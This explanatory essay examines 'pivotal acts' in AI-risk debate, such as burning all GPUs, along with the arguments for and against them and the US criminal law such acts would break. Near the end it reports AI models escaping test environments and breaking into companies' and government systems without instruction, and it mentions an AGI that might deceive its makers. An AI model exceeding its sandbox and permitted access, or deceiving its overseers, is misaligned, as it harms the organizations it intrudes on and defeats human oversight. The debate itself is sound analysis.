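# Would an AI lab's pivotal act be illegal, and would governments stop it?

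## What a pivotal act is and why some thought one necessary

In writing on the risks of advanced AI, a pivotal act is a single action that decisively improves humanity's chance of surviving the technology. The term comes from a small circle of researchers around Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on smarter-than-human AI since 2000. They were considering what the first group to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do with it. An AGI is an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some of the researchers concluded that the first group to build one would have to stop everyone else from building another. Yudkowsky's stock example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips AI companies use to train their models.

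A private company that destroyed its competitors' hardware would be committing crimes almost anywhere, and a government that learned of the plan might intervene before the company acted. Critics have made both points. How far they are right depends on what counts as a pivotal act. Destroying competitors' hardware is the famous example, but it is misleading, because the definition allows a far wider range of means. It also sets a much stricter standard for results than most people who use the phrase apply.

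### The definition

Yudkowsky wrote up the term in 2015 on Arbital, a website where he was drafting background reading on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what their makers intend. Arbital's *Pivotal act* limits the term to "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later." The opposite is an existential catastrophe, which makes a large negative difference over the same span. Almost no good deed would still matter after that long unless it affected whether humanity survived or what kind of future it got. By late 2021 researchers were using the phrase for good events that "upset the current gameboard", either securing a win or making one far more likely.

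A pivotal act, as Yudkowsky uses the term, greatly changes the odds that superintelligence turns out well. He compares the situation to a deck of cards with a few aces, each representing a superintelligence, where a red ace means a good outcome and a black ace means ruin. Cards are dealt until an ace turns up. Changing the aces in the deck from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. Going from 50% red to 51% would be well worth doing, but Yudkowsky does not count it as pivotal, because the players would still face much the same game. By this standard, curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market and proving the Riemann hypothesis are not pivotal acts.

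Yudkowsky defined "pivotal act" strictly because he expected people to stretch the term. If a funder offers grants for AI safety, for example, a researcher who already knows how to write a paper on driverless trucks and unemployment could argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries race to build AI. Even if every link held, the paper would change almost nothing, since it would be one small influence among a great many. Yudkowsky called this a bait and switch, because the threat of extinction attracts money that then goes to work academics would have done anyway.

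He held AI designs to the same standard. An AI that can only output machine-checked proofs of theorems chosen in advance might be very safe. But nobody had found a way to save the world by learning that those theorems are provable, so Arbital does not count such an AI as pivotal.

In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, Raemon complains that readers had begun applying the term more loosely, to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A delay counts only if someone has a use for the extra time. A commenter under the post argued that a six-year delay is enough if a second plan will succeed provided humanity survives that long.

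### Peaceful and forcible examples

The definition does not mention force. In Arbital's most detailed example, the operators of a limited AI have it build a device for scanning human brains, then run software copies of fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed. The copies can do a century of work in under four days. They still have to solve alignment, and they might fail, but the act counts as pivotal because they can do far more work than everyone else in the time available. Enhancing human intelligence also qualifies if the best enhanced people end up significantly smarter than the smartest unenhanced people, but an expensive and unreliable gain of five IQ points would not be enough.

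Neither of these requires anyone to touch a competitor's property. But the same list includes using a limited AI to "prevent the origin of all hostile superintelligences", ideally only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. An act that does this by shutting down other AI projects without their consent is a forcible pivotal act, and the argument about crime and seizure is nearly always about such acts.

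The distinction between peaceful and forcible acts is less clear than the list suggests. Some defenders who would rather not destroy hardware have proposed that the fast-running researchers monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before one becomes dangerous. This is more targeted than destroying hardware everywhere, but intervening at someone else's data centre is still force. Even after spending centuries of their own time on alignment, the researchers will still have rivals to deal with. Yudkowsky also listed, as a borderline case, a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies.

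### The argument that someone must do it

The defenders' case has four steps:

1. Soon after one group can build AGI, several others will be able to.
2. One careless group is enough to kill everyone.
3. So the first group with an aligned AI must use it to prevent the rest from building theirs.
4. Nothing weak enough to be plainly safe would prevent them.

Yudkowsky gave the fullest version of this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons why he expects AGI to end in human extinction. He observed that GPUs are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. He estimated that two years after the leading group gains the capability to destroy the world, five other groups will have it too. In his view, the large players could gain time if they all held back together, but smaller players with less computing power would eventually catch up. Several companies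 are now clearly trying to build AGI. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) describes the leading AI companies' stated goal as AI that can do anything a human can do, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own.

The claim that one careless group is enough rests on Yudkowsky's view that an AGI without working alignment kills everybody, and that nobody gets a second try. Many people who take the danger seriously are less certain. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) and disagreed with him on much, including pivotal acts. He still grants that powerful AI systems have "a good chance" of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that the world might respond in a totally unproductive way even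 if everyone agreed about the risk.

The argument may need only a good chance of catastrophe, rather than near-certainty, as long as new careless projects keep starting. If each one carried an independent one-in-ten risk, ten of them would bring the total risk to about 65%.

The leading lab can't solve this problem through restraint. A lab can always make a safe system by making a weak one, but Yudkowsky compares such a system to a sponge, which is very safe but wouldn't stop Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later. He chose Facebook's lab because its leaders openly disdained talk of AGI safety. Proponents of a pivotal act therefore say the first group must use its AI to do something that changes everyone else's situation too.

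This is also where the argument is weakest. The first two steps imply that somebody must prevent the careless projects, but not that the first lab must. States might do it, or many institutions might do it together, an approach that the AI researcher Andrew Critch prefers and calls a pivotal process. The conclusion that the first lab must act also requires the premise that nobody else will act in time. Yudkowsky more or less added this premise in *AGI Ruin*, where he argued that only a complete halt to hardware and software progress across the whole Earth would remove the deadline, and that simply deciding not to build AGI was not an option.

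Some people hope for a gentler option, which Yudkowsky calls a "pivotal weak act". An AI too weak to be dangerous would have to be able to do it, and it would have to stop every other AGI project and be beyond what people can already do without the AI. He argued that no such act exists. He reasoned that if people could stop the other projects without an AI, they could do it now. They cannot, because the people running those projects do not want to be stopped and are about equally capable. The AI would therefore have to do things its makers could not have worked out themselves, and an AI that can do that is dangerous unless its makers have aligned it. He gave the example of releasing a chatbot on Twitter to improve public debate, which would be pleasant but would not stop any other project.

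This argument rests on people having searched and found nothing, and on a decent reason to expect further searches to fail, so it falls short of a proof. But it persuaded at least one opponent. Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) quotes the passage, calls it correct, and draws the opposite conclusion, that if stopping everyone takes that much power, no single actor should try to do it alone.

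A commenter under Raemon's post raised a different objection, that the term pushes people to imagine heroic acts when the safety of complicated systems mostly comes from other things, such as the many layers of defence engineers build into a nuclear power plant. The commenter conceded that a SWAT team landing in the control room could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster, but said that nobody designs for that. A defender replied that a general rule against heroics doesn't cover exceptions, and that anyone who relies on it too heavily will die in the exceptional case.

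The defender is right about general rules, but that does not show that AGI is an exception. The two really disagree about whether partial measures can add up before the first careless project finishes, which is a question of fact. Raemon's reply, which seems the most sensible in the thread, is that perhaps no single act is needed, but a plan, or several plans together, should eventually end the danger, and many plans that sound helpful never do.

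### Burning all the GPUs

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip originally designed to draw images for video games. It performs thousands of simple calculations at once, which suits it to training large AI models, because training consists mostly of multiplying enormous tables of numbers, adjusting them slightly and multiplying again. Companies spread this work over many thousands of GPUs for weeks or months. Ordinary processors can do the same calculations, but far too slowly to be useful. If someone destroyed every GPU and every similar chip, such as Google's own AI chips, training of the most advanced models would stop everywhere until factories made replacements. To keep it from resuming, they would also have to disable the factories or keep destroying the new chips.

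In the version that Yudkowsky described in 2021, an AGI builds microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and melt only GPUs. *AGI Ruin* says that nobody should want to do this with a powerful AGI, since machines that hunt for chips all over a complicated world would be needlessly hard to align. Yudkowsky chose the example as "a mild overestimate for the rough power level" that an actual pivotal act would need. He also wanted an example that he could truthfully say he wasn't proposing if challenged, because every pivotal act he knew of lay outside the Overton window, the range of policies that the public and politicians will consider at a given time.

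The disclaimer covers less than it seems to, because burning GPUs stands in for something Yudkowsky considered about as shocking. In 2021 he also said that he had another act in mind that was easier to align and likewise outside the Overton window, but he did not say what it was. One reader of that exchange asked whether the disclaimer had ever reassured anyone who was worried, and another said that it had worked on them. Critch was unsure whether Yudkowsky was telling labs to plan on burning other people's GPUs, but thought that he "could certainly be read that way". Yudkowsky replied that he had used the phrase about burning GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary", and that vaguer proposals only sound milder.

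In the same essay, he wrote that he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Someone who thinks the alternative is nearly certain extinction would probably plan around a law against destroying property rather than let it stop him.

Yudkowsky and MIRI have since put their effort elsewhere. MIRI (2025) told donors that it had worked mainly on technical research until about 2022 and had since turned to raising the alarm. By 2023, Yudkowsky was calling on governments to shut down the large computing clusters by international agreement, which would achieve the same result as a pivotal act, but by public means. The older argument for a pivotal act still applies for anyone who expects public means to fail.

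### Three claims inside one objection

The usual objection to a forcible pivotal act links three separate claims: it would be a crime, so it would frighten everyone, so the government would step in. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

Whether a pivotal act would be illegal depends on the act and the laws that apply to it. A lab that planned to burn GPUs would need staff willing to violate, in Critch's words, "private property laws and state boundaries", which is hard to dispute. A lab that scanned the brains of fifty volunteers would raise different legal questions.

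Critch expects a lab known to be planning a pivotal act to frighten its rivals into racing to "get there first" in the years before anyone acts. Whether the act is legal would matter little to the rivals, because they fear losing. A government could authorise the act by statute, which would make it lawful at home but probably more alarming abroad. Fifty researchers thinking at 10,000 times normal speed might alarm people just as much without breaking into anything.

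The claim that the state would seize the team and its AI afterwards is about power. Wei Dai, a computer scientist and long-standing participant in these debates, raised it in 2021 as an objection to the suggestion that a lab might shelter under a small country such as Singapore. Yudkowsky answered that a country with an ally able to melt arbitrary objects makes an unattractive target. Who is right depends on what the AI can do by then and on whether soldiers or police can reach it first. The claim is also in tension with the one about provocation, because the easier it would be for a state to take the AI away, the less reason anyone has to panic about the lab that owns it.

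## Critch's case against planning one, and the replies

Andrew Critch argued against forcible pivotal acts in two 2022 posts, *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (19 April) and *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (17 June). He focuses on a lab's decision to carry out such an act, made years before it has AGI, whereas most people who object to burning the world's GPUs focus on the act itself. He argues that the decision itself does harm, possibly enough to outweigh the act's benefit or to keep the act from ever happening.

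He wrote the first post because he kept hearing the idea from dozens of people, by his count. Some said jokingly that a lab should melt all the chip factories as soon as it had AGI, and backed off when he pressed them. But at least a dozen were serious, and told him that labs ought to shut down their rivals by force because otherwise nobody would. Critch was relieved that the successful labs (he named OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic) did not seem to agree. In 2024, a commenter on Seth Herd's post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* still expected labs to leave each other alone, since blocking a rival would be risky, "probably illegal" and none of their business.

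Critch uses the word "force" broadly. His examples include hacking into competitors' systems to destroy their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, and threatening them until they shut down. He also includes flooding the media with AI-written campaigns that get competitors closed "by legal means", which might not break any law.

### Harm before anyone acts

A lab that means to shut down everyone else has to hire people who will go along with it. Critch expects such people to distrust other institutions, which then won't want to work with them. The team's members will probably come to distrust each other too. As the team grows, its members no longer know one another well, some leave for other labs, and a new hire who doubts the plan starts to look like someone who might betray it. If the team does get a powerful AI, its members will feel pressure to use it before competitors can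 shut them down or defend themselves, which is a bad frame of mind for deciding whether an AI is safe.

The June post adds a warning for the chief executive that an employee willing to violate another company's boundaries for the greater good might one day, for the same reason, walk out with the lab's own AGI on a thumb drive. The lab has chosen its staff for the trait that creates this risk. This is the best of the points about staff because it requires no guesses about office politics.

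The effects outside the lab matter more. Staff change jobs and talk, so rivals will probably hear of the plan. They will want to finish first so that they keep some control over the future and can try their own theories of how to align an AI. Critch also expects them to fear for their physical safety, since a raid on their hardware might go wrong and hurt them. Rivals who are frightened and think the winner takes everything will take more risks and build AGI less carefully.

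Critch offers this as a prediction and cites no lab that has tried it. Neither post says that a government would nationalize the lab or send soldiers to seize its AI. In the April post, Critch worries mainly about competitors. The June post mentions violated property laws and state boundaries, and calls a shared effort safer because of "the dynamics it would create between labs and militaries", but doesn't say what the militaries would do. Wei Dai does predict seizure, but Critch's argument could hold without that prediction.

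Some of the replies address the argument about fear. One commenter doubted that planning a pivotal act would add much to a race that already had plenty of causes. Critch's remark about the successful labs supports this doubt, because if they did not hold the pivotal act philosophy in 2022, something else was driving them. But such a plan could still make the race worse, since a company already hurrying to make money will hurry more if it also thinks a competitor plans to shut it down by force.

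The blogger Scott Alexander agreed that nobody should found a company in order to commit a pivotal act, but he suggested a norm for people who find themselves able to commit one. Under this norm, a good person should take the opportunity, and other good people should be equally happy with that, so they would have no reason to race one another. Alexander admitted that "good" and "bad" were simplistic terms, but he thought that more moral complexity would not change much. It probably would, because Critch expects labs to race partly over their different theories of alignment, and a lab can believe that its rival's staff mean well but are about to kill everyone by mistake.

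Another commenter proposed a contract between the labs, which does more to remove the cause of the fear. Every lab would promise to stop work if the first AGI or its makers asked, and the makers would promise to treat the others well. The makers would then need force only against the few labs that refused to sign. Someone would still have to make the winner keep its promise, and by then the winner might be stronger than everyone else.

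Under the June post, a commenter argued that a lab's early intentions hardly matter. Once the lab has an aligned AGI, it will ask the AGI what to do, and the AGI will correctly judge whether a unilateral act is a good idea and persuade its owners accordingly. Since everyone can foresee this, the commenter did not expect a lab's stated plans to affect the race.

This reply fails because rivals have to decide how fast to go before the AGI exists, when they can't yet check whether it will be aligned. If they did believe the argument, they would have reason to fear every leading lab, including any that had sworn off pivotal acts.

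### Whether outsiders would act on the evidence

Critch accepts much of the argument for force, including the claim that if other projects keep running after the first safe one, one of them will probably kill everyone. People who make the argument usually say that the first group would be "allowing" this, but Critch would say that the world allows it. Their wording makes one company responsible for the whole planet before anyone has argued that it should be.

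One reader thought that even this conceded too much, and argued that the first safe AI could help people withstand the others, for example by deploying vaccines against new viruses or by shutting down only the AIs that attacked. The same reader later admitted that careless projects might outpace a careful one.

Critch's alternative starts before AGI. A lab working toward AGI will probably develop surprising abilities along the way, and it can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. Critch wrote that there were "many viable options" for regulating AI without leaving the whole job to one lab, and one reader replied by asking him for three.

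John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubted that governments were failing to act for lack of evidence. His example was gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more infectious or more deadly to study them. Governments had seen frightening demonstrations and had plenty of proposals, but the world still had not banned it. He expected AI to be harder to ban, since people know what a plague looks like and gain-of-function research has no giant economic incentive behind it. About a year later, he said he should probably lose some credit for the comment because governments had moved at least slightly closer to stopping AI work, though he still did not expect a ban.

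The comparison is a serious problem for Critch's alternative, but it doesn't answer the argument about fear, because planning a pivotal act could make rivals reckless even if regulation were hopeless. When another commenter drew this distinction, Wentworth agreed, but thought a unilateral act was still far easier to carry out than joint action by the world's governments. Critch objected that Wentworth was judging the act without the years of planning before it. Wentworth replied that what mattered was which route left humanity more likely to survive. He thought aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of carrying one out by "multiple orders of magnitude", even allowing for how others would react.

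Wentworth is right that somebody has to make the comparison, and Critch doesn't make it. But multiple orders of magnitude is a lot to claim without a calculation, and another commenter gave a reason to doubt it. A team that melted the world's GPUs would make an enemy of every government, and countries would rebuild the factories, so the team would need an AI that could defeat every army and might have to govern the world afterwards. Building an AI that could do all that safely might be about as hard as solving alignment completely, which the plan was supposed to avoid. Wentworth agreed that melting the GPUs would not be enough on its own, and suggested that AI-driven propaganda might work without angering governments.

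Critch also published the April post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter thought the real disagreement was over how far anyone could persuade bodies such as the UN. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," the commenter wrote. But they agreed with Critch about the downsides of calling for force, and thought it especially pointless to urge labs to use force if one has little influence over them.

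A reader on that forum also led Critch to change his wording. He had written of "legitimate" global regulation, and the reader objected that the word blurred several different complaints together. The reader thought the important point was that if a private lab tried to stop everyone else from building AI, "they will notice and get mad at you". Critch called this his favourite piece of feedback and replaced the phrase with one about "a broader base of consensual actors". So his objection rests mainly on consent, and finding a legal way to shut down every other lab would not answer it. This also explains why a lawful media campaign could appear on his list of forcible methods.

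### Who should hold the off switch

Critch accepts what he calls Idea A, for "Alright", which is that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as when an AGI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. He suggests non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that wrecks electronics. Idea B, for "Bad", is that the labs developing AGI should be the ones planning to build such tools. He rejects it because it would cause fear and racing, and because an AGI that designs or carries out the attack might be deceiving its makers.

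Idea A already involves a lot of force, some of it apparently aimed at other countries. Critch and his opponents agree that somebody may have to destroy other people's computers, but they disagree about who should do it.

Yudkowsky replied that Idea A sounded "obviously impossible in real life". He told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, since that should be far easier. Critch answered that "from outside the universe" he might take Yudkowsky's side of the bet, but he didn't think giving up on mainstream institutions was productive. If the odds are that poor, Idea A is worth working towards, but nobody should count on it.

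In June, Critch gave an example of what a shared effort might produce, which he calls an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites, would become much more secure, and a network of pulse emitters would shut down any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed all of it, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part.

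Critch thinks the process would be safer because it would not have to change the whole world at once. He also thinks it would be easier, because it would set off fewer alarms and would not require staff who think like "villains", a word he takes from Wentworth. He does not predict that the process will succeed, and he asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that the immune system would be enough.

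Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He also asked whether AI drones would kill the leaders who objected, and whether the "world global dictatorship" in charge would stay friendly to its citizens. The questions are sarcastic but fair. If the network covers only the countries that agree to it, a careless project can move to one that doesn't, and extending the network to those countries means attacking them.

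A commenter who had built hardware and software systems was doubtful about the emitters because a non-nuclear pulse weapon is probably still a warhead with a small explosion, so a false alarm would mean firing a missile at somebody. The commenter also asked what a US-based network would do about a rogue AI in China or Russia. Another participant worried that imprecise detectors would shut down everything if they were quick to fire and miss the rogue AI if they were slow to fire. Constant updates might make the detectors more accurate but would give an attacker more ways to break in.

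These replies show that Critch's example is unfinished, and they partly answer the argument about fear. Countries that refused to join would have reason to be afraid, so a process might provoke some of the same panic. But they would at least have seen the agreement coming and could bargain over its terms, unlike competitors who learn from a former employee that a lab plans to destroy their hardware. Yudkowsky did not argue that a lab could plan to burn GPUs without alarming anyone.

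### Ruling acts out in advance

Rob Bensinger of MIRI welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to giving up on pivotal acts. He guessed that humanity would need something fairly local and act-like, even if it was milder than melting GPUs. He thought the problem was already too hard to discard options. He worried that plans with many steps and participants would hide the part meant to save the world, making its flaws hard to spot. He also expected committees to slow down plans that might otherwise have worked.

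All four are reasons to keep studying pivotal acts, but none is about how a rival lab would react. Bensinger came closer when he responded to Critch's claim that a process would be safer. He argued that a policy can be less likely to cause a disaster and yet more likely to be followed by one. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which reduced the risk of harm from the tests, but the lack of testing did much more damage. Similarly, labs that swear off pivotal acts might do less harm themselves but leave humanity in more danger. The distinction is a good one, but Critch can use it too. If a lab's plan makes its rivals careless, disaster becomes more likely whether or not the lab causes it.

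Bensinger also thought Critch was pushing to stigmatize discussion of pivotal acts. He considered this unwise even for someone who saw only a 10% chance that humanity would need one, because the stigma would slightly improve humanity's odds if no act was needed but leave it unprepared if one was.

Whether he is right depends on how much harm the stigma does if humanity needs a pivotal act, and how much good it does if humanity doesn't. If the chance that humanity needs one is 10%, the stigma is worth having unless the harm is more than nine times the good. The threshold rises to nineteen times at 5% and forty-nine times at 2%. Bensinger assumed that the good would be slight, but anyone who believes Critch about fear and racing will think it is larger.

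Bensinger's case for open discussion is much stronger for academics than for lab leaders. Academics could study pivotal acts for years without giving any lab a reason to hurry, but when a lab's own leaders discuss them, competitors have to wonder whether the lab plans to carry one out.

Another commenter traced the whole dispute to how people imagine progress. Those who expect gradual change look for many small improvements, such as a process that would probably get a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. The strict definition of a pivotal act excludes such improvements. *Continuity assumptions* calls the opposite picture "Discrete World". In it, an AI is either too weak to kill anyone or help with alignment, or strong enough to do both. Acts are likewise either weak or pivotal, and what researchers learn from weak systems usually fails on strong ones. Small improvements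 would be much less likely to add up to safety in such a world.

The commenter suspected that Bensinger had a taste for sudden change and had found arguments for it afterwards. Bensinger denied having any such general taste and felt that the commenter had misunderstood almost every part of his view. He said that an invention doesn't work until the day it does, and that a general intelligence will be able to do things that narrower machines can't. He compared a pivotal act to a key for one particular lock.

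The commenter guessed that planned pivotal acts had a 2–5% chance of being the solution. Bensinger thought that, if the future is saved, there is about the same chance that pivotal processes will be what saves it. Critch gave no figure. Bensinger then proposed that each side publicly encourage people to take the other's option seriously, while admitting how unlikely it thought that option was.

If Critch is right about fear, preparing a pivotal act is worse than working on a pivotal process with the same 3% chance of success. Someone whose work on a pivotal process fails has mostly wasted some time, but a lab preparing a pivotal act may frighten its competitors for years, which does damage even if the lab never acts.

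### A unilateral plan meant to frighten fewer people

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, accepted in a 2024 LessWrong comment that a plan to ignore the law and act unilaterally on the whole world looks hostile and could provoke others into acting against the project first. But critics of pivotal acts tend to assume that AI will advance slowly, with many groups at a similar level. Kosoy asked what a single lab should do if that assumption is wrong and the lab can build an aligned AI, but no trustworthy international project exists.

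The main rule in Kosoy's answer is that nobody should predictably come to regret supporting the project or failing to oppose it. The lab would also commit to obeying the law, except as far as necessary to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war or worse.

This reply addresses a rival's fears more directly than the others do. A competitor that expects to keep its property and share in the benefits has much less reason to race or strike first. But it has to believe the promise, and the lab can't prove in advance that it will keep its word once nobody can force it to. The exception for catastrophes is another problem, because it would let the lab sabotage a competitor that was about to launch a dangerous AI. Few labs think their own AI is the dangerous one, so they could all accept the rule in good faith and still disagree, just before a launch, about whether the exception applied.

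## Which pivotal acts would break the law

Most forcible pivotal acts would be crimes in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are headquartered. Of the four kinds of force in Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, hacking into rivals' computers and wrecking their hardware are plainly illegal. Threats are almost always illegal too, though the legal basis is less obvious. A media campaign could be lawful.

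### Sabotage, threats and persuasion

The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to knowingly send a program or command to a computer and intentionally damage it without authorization. A first offence can bring ten years in prison, or life if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes a death. The Act applies to any computer that affects interstate or foreign commerce, including those in every AI company's data centres. A lab that set out to wipe a rival's servers would have no obvious defence.

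State law mostly governs the physical destruction of private property, and every state punishes it. Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which contains most federal criminal law, adds separate sections on bombing or burning property used in interstate commerce and on destroying government property, communication lines, energy facilities and national defence materials. A lawyer might argue that a microscopic machine that melts chips uses neither fire nor explosives, but this would not help much if the machine also melted the Pentagon's chips, because destroying government property is a separate crime.

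The heaviest penalties come from a section on "acts of terrorism transcending national boundaries". Prosecutors would have to prove that some of the conduct happened abroad and some in the United States, and that the defendants illegally damaged property in the United States, creating a substantial risk of serious injury to someone. They would also have to prove a federal connection, such as an effect on interstate commerce. The damage alone carries up to 25 years in prison, and if someone dies, the sentence can be life imprisonment or death. The judge cannot grant probation.

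The risk of injury would probably decide such a case. Critch imagines robots that do not directly harm anyone, and a robot that quietly ruined the chips in one empty server hall might put nobody in danger. Burning all the world's GPUs would endanger people, since driverless cars and some hospital equipment rely on them. Despite its name, the offence does not require a political motive. The separate definition of a "federal crime of terrorism" does require an aim to coerce, influence or punish a government, so a lab that only wanted to stop its competitors might fall outside that definition and still face the 25 years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Terrorism Transcending National Boundaries* describes the law's purpose as reaching violent international terrorism. The law's wording also fits burning the GPUs, although Congress surely never had that in mind.

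The same section covers conspiracy, with the same maximum sentence as the completed crime. Lab staff could therefore commit an offence by agreeing on the plan, years before they had an AGI. Prosecuting them would be hard if they only vaguely agreed that somebody should melt the chip factories one day, and much easier if they had a budget and a design for the robots.

It is less clear whether a lab would commit extortion by threatening rivals to make them shut down. The Hobbs Act (*18 USC 1951*) provides up to twenty years in prison for obstructing commerce by robbery or extortion. But in *Scheidler v. National Organization for Women* (2003), the Supreme Court held that anti-abortion protesters who forced clinics to close had not committed extortion, because they had not obtained the clinics' property. When the case returned in 2006, the Court ruled that violence breaks the Hobbs Act only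 if it furthers robbery or extortion, according to FindLaw's summary. A lab that demanded only that its rivals stop would resemble those protesters, while demanding their chips or models would look more like extortion.

This point would not help the lab much, because threatening to commit the cross-border terrorism offence is itself punishable by up to ten years in prison, and many states punish people who coerce others by threatening their property.

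A media campaign could be legal, because the First Amendment protects true statements and honest opinions about a competitor's AI. Lies could lead to lawsuits for defamation or false advertising, but rarely to prison. Wentworth suggests that AI-driven propaganda might succeed where melting GPUs would not, and it is also the pivotal act that the law is least equipped to stop. If an AI persuaded Congress to close every rival, its owners might not have broken any law.

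### The necessity defence

A lab on trial for burning the world's GPUs would presumably reply that it had saved everyone's life. American courts recognise a version of this argument, called necessity, in which defendants admit the act and contend that it prevented something worse. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court set out the usual requirements:

1. The defendants faced a choice of evils and chose the lesser one.
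2. They acted to prevent imminent harm.
3. They reasonably expected their conduct to avert that harm directly.
4. They had no legal alternative.

The defendants in *Schoon* splashed fake blood around a tax office in Tucson to protest against American policy in El Salvador, and the court rejected their defence. Their protest would not have ended the war. A lab would do better on the third requirement, because destroying GPUs does stop people from training AI on them.

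The imminence requirement is harder to meet. Courts have in mind a spreading fire or an attack that is about to happen, not a competitor that might finish a dangerous AGI in six months. Yudkowsky argues that waiting until the danger is obvious means waiting too long. The defence was never designed for prevention that far ahead, even if he is right about AI.

The hardest part of a necessity defence for the lab would be showing that it had no legal alternative. In *United States v. Bailey* (1980), a case about escaped prisoners, the Supreme Court held that necessity fails if the defendant had a reasonable, legal way to avoid the harm. Prosecutors would ask why the lab had not shown its AI to the government and asked for help. If the lab had kept the AI secret so that nobody could seize it, it would have chosen to give up that alternative. If it had asked and officials had refused or delayed,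 its defence would be much stronger, but officials would then know about the AI and could try to seize it.

California, where all three companies are based, also denies the necessity defence to anyone who substantially contributed to the emergency, and a lab that spent years racing to build AGI would struggle to deny that it had. The Supreme Court remarked in *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001) that it was an open question whether federal courts can recognise the defence when Congress has not written it into a statute. The Court added that necessity cannot succeed where Congress has already weighed the competing harms. If Congress considered a ban on superintelligence and voted it down, prosecutors would cite the vote.

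### Foreign targets and government orders

If a lab destroyed only a data centre in China, it would not break the section on cross-border terrorism, which requires damage to property in the United States. The CFAA would still apply to hacking, because it covers foreign computers whose use affects American commerce. Another section of Title 18 forbids conspiring in the United States to destroy certain property, including government buildings and public utilities, in a country with which the United States is at peace. The lab would also break Chinese law. Burning every GPU would be a crime in nearly every country.

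Government approval can make some pivotal acts legal under US law. The CFAA exempts lawfully authorized work by American intelligence and law enforcement agencies, so hacking that would otherwise send a lab's staff to prison could be legal as part of an intelligence operation. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, and nobody has stood trial for building it.

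But a president's approval would not make every pivotal act legal, because the statute on covert action bars the president from authorising anything that would violate the Constitution or a federal statute. The government would need a legal basis, probably a new law, to destroy American companies' chips, and it might have to compensate the owners.

Approval from the US government would do very little to make a pivotal act legal abroad. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorization. China would see an attack on its data centres as worse if the US government had ordered it, because it would then be an attack by a state.

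### When nobody gave the order

All of this assumes that somebody at the lab decided to commit the act. In 2026, several companies found that their models had broken into other organizations' computers without anyone telling them to. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for information that would help with a task (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). Anthropic then announced that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations during testing. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) described this as the second such disclosure by a major lab that month. Meta made a similar admission. By October, Anthropic had also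 reported that its agents had meddled with government websites (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*).

After the Hugging Face break-in, Congress opened inquiries and the Senate held a hearing, but in early October lawyers were still arguing about whether anyone could be charged. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the Senate that reports on the break-in would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But a prosecution would be difficult because AI agents, not an employee, did the hacking. Johnson (2026) explained in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, and no employee had directed the models to hack anyone. Leonard Bailey, who once led the Justice Department's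 cybersecurity unit, said he would not look to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for a charge. Others suggested civil lawsuits or fines from the Federal Trade Commission.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, thought that the first company could say it had not known its models would do such a thing, but that no company could use this excuse after three or four incidents. Kajunju has the stronger argument on fairness, but knowing that a model might break in somewhere is not the same as knowing that it is breaking into a particular computer.

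These cases suggest a loophole for a pivotal act. A lab could tell its AGI to prevent anyone else from building one, leave the method to the AGI, and then claim it hadn't expected the AGI to melt GPUs. But the loophole is smallest for the labs most likely to want it, because a lab with good evidence that its AGI was aligned would struggle to convince a jury that it never intended the result.

### An AI that refuses illegal orders

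In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argued that developers should build AI agents, at least for high-stakes work such as government, to obey a broad set of laws, including the core of criminal and constitutional law. The AI would be loyal to its owners only within those limits, so it would refuse a chief executive's order to burn a competitor's GPUs. This would stop the plan before prosecutors got involved.

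A law-following AI would stop even people whom the threat of prison did not deter. But a lab planning a forcible pivotal act would have no reason to build one unless it was required to. The AI would also need to judge hard questions, such as whether a president's order was valid or a necessity defence would succeed. The 2026 break-ins show that companies cannot yet reliably stop their models from breaking into computers, even when nobody wants the models to do so.

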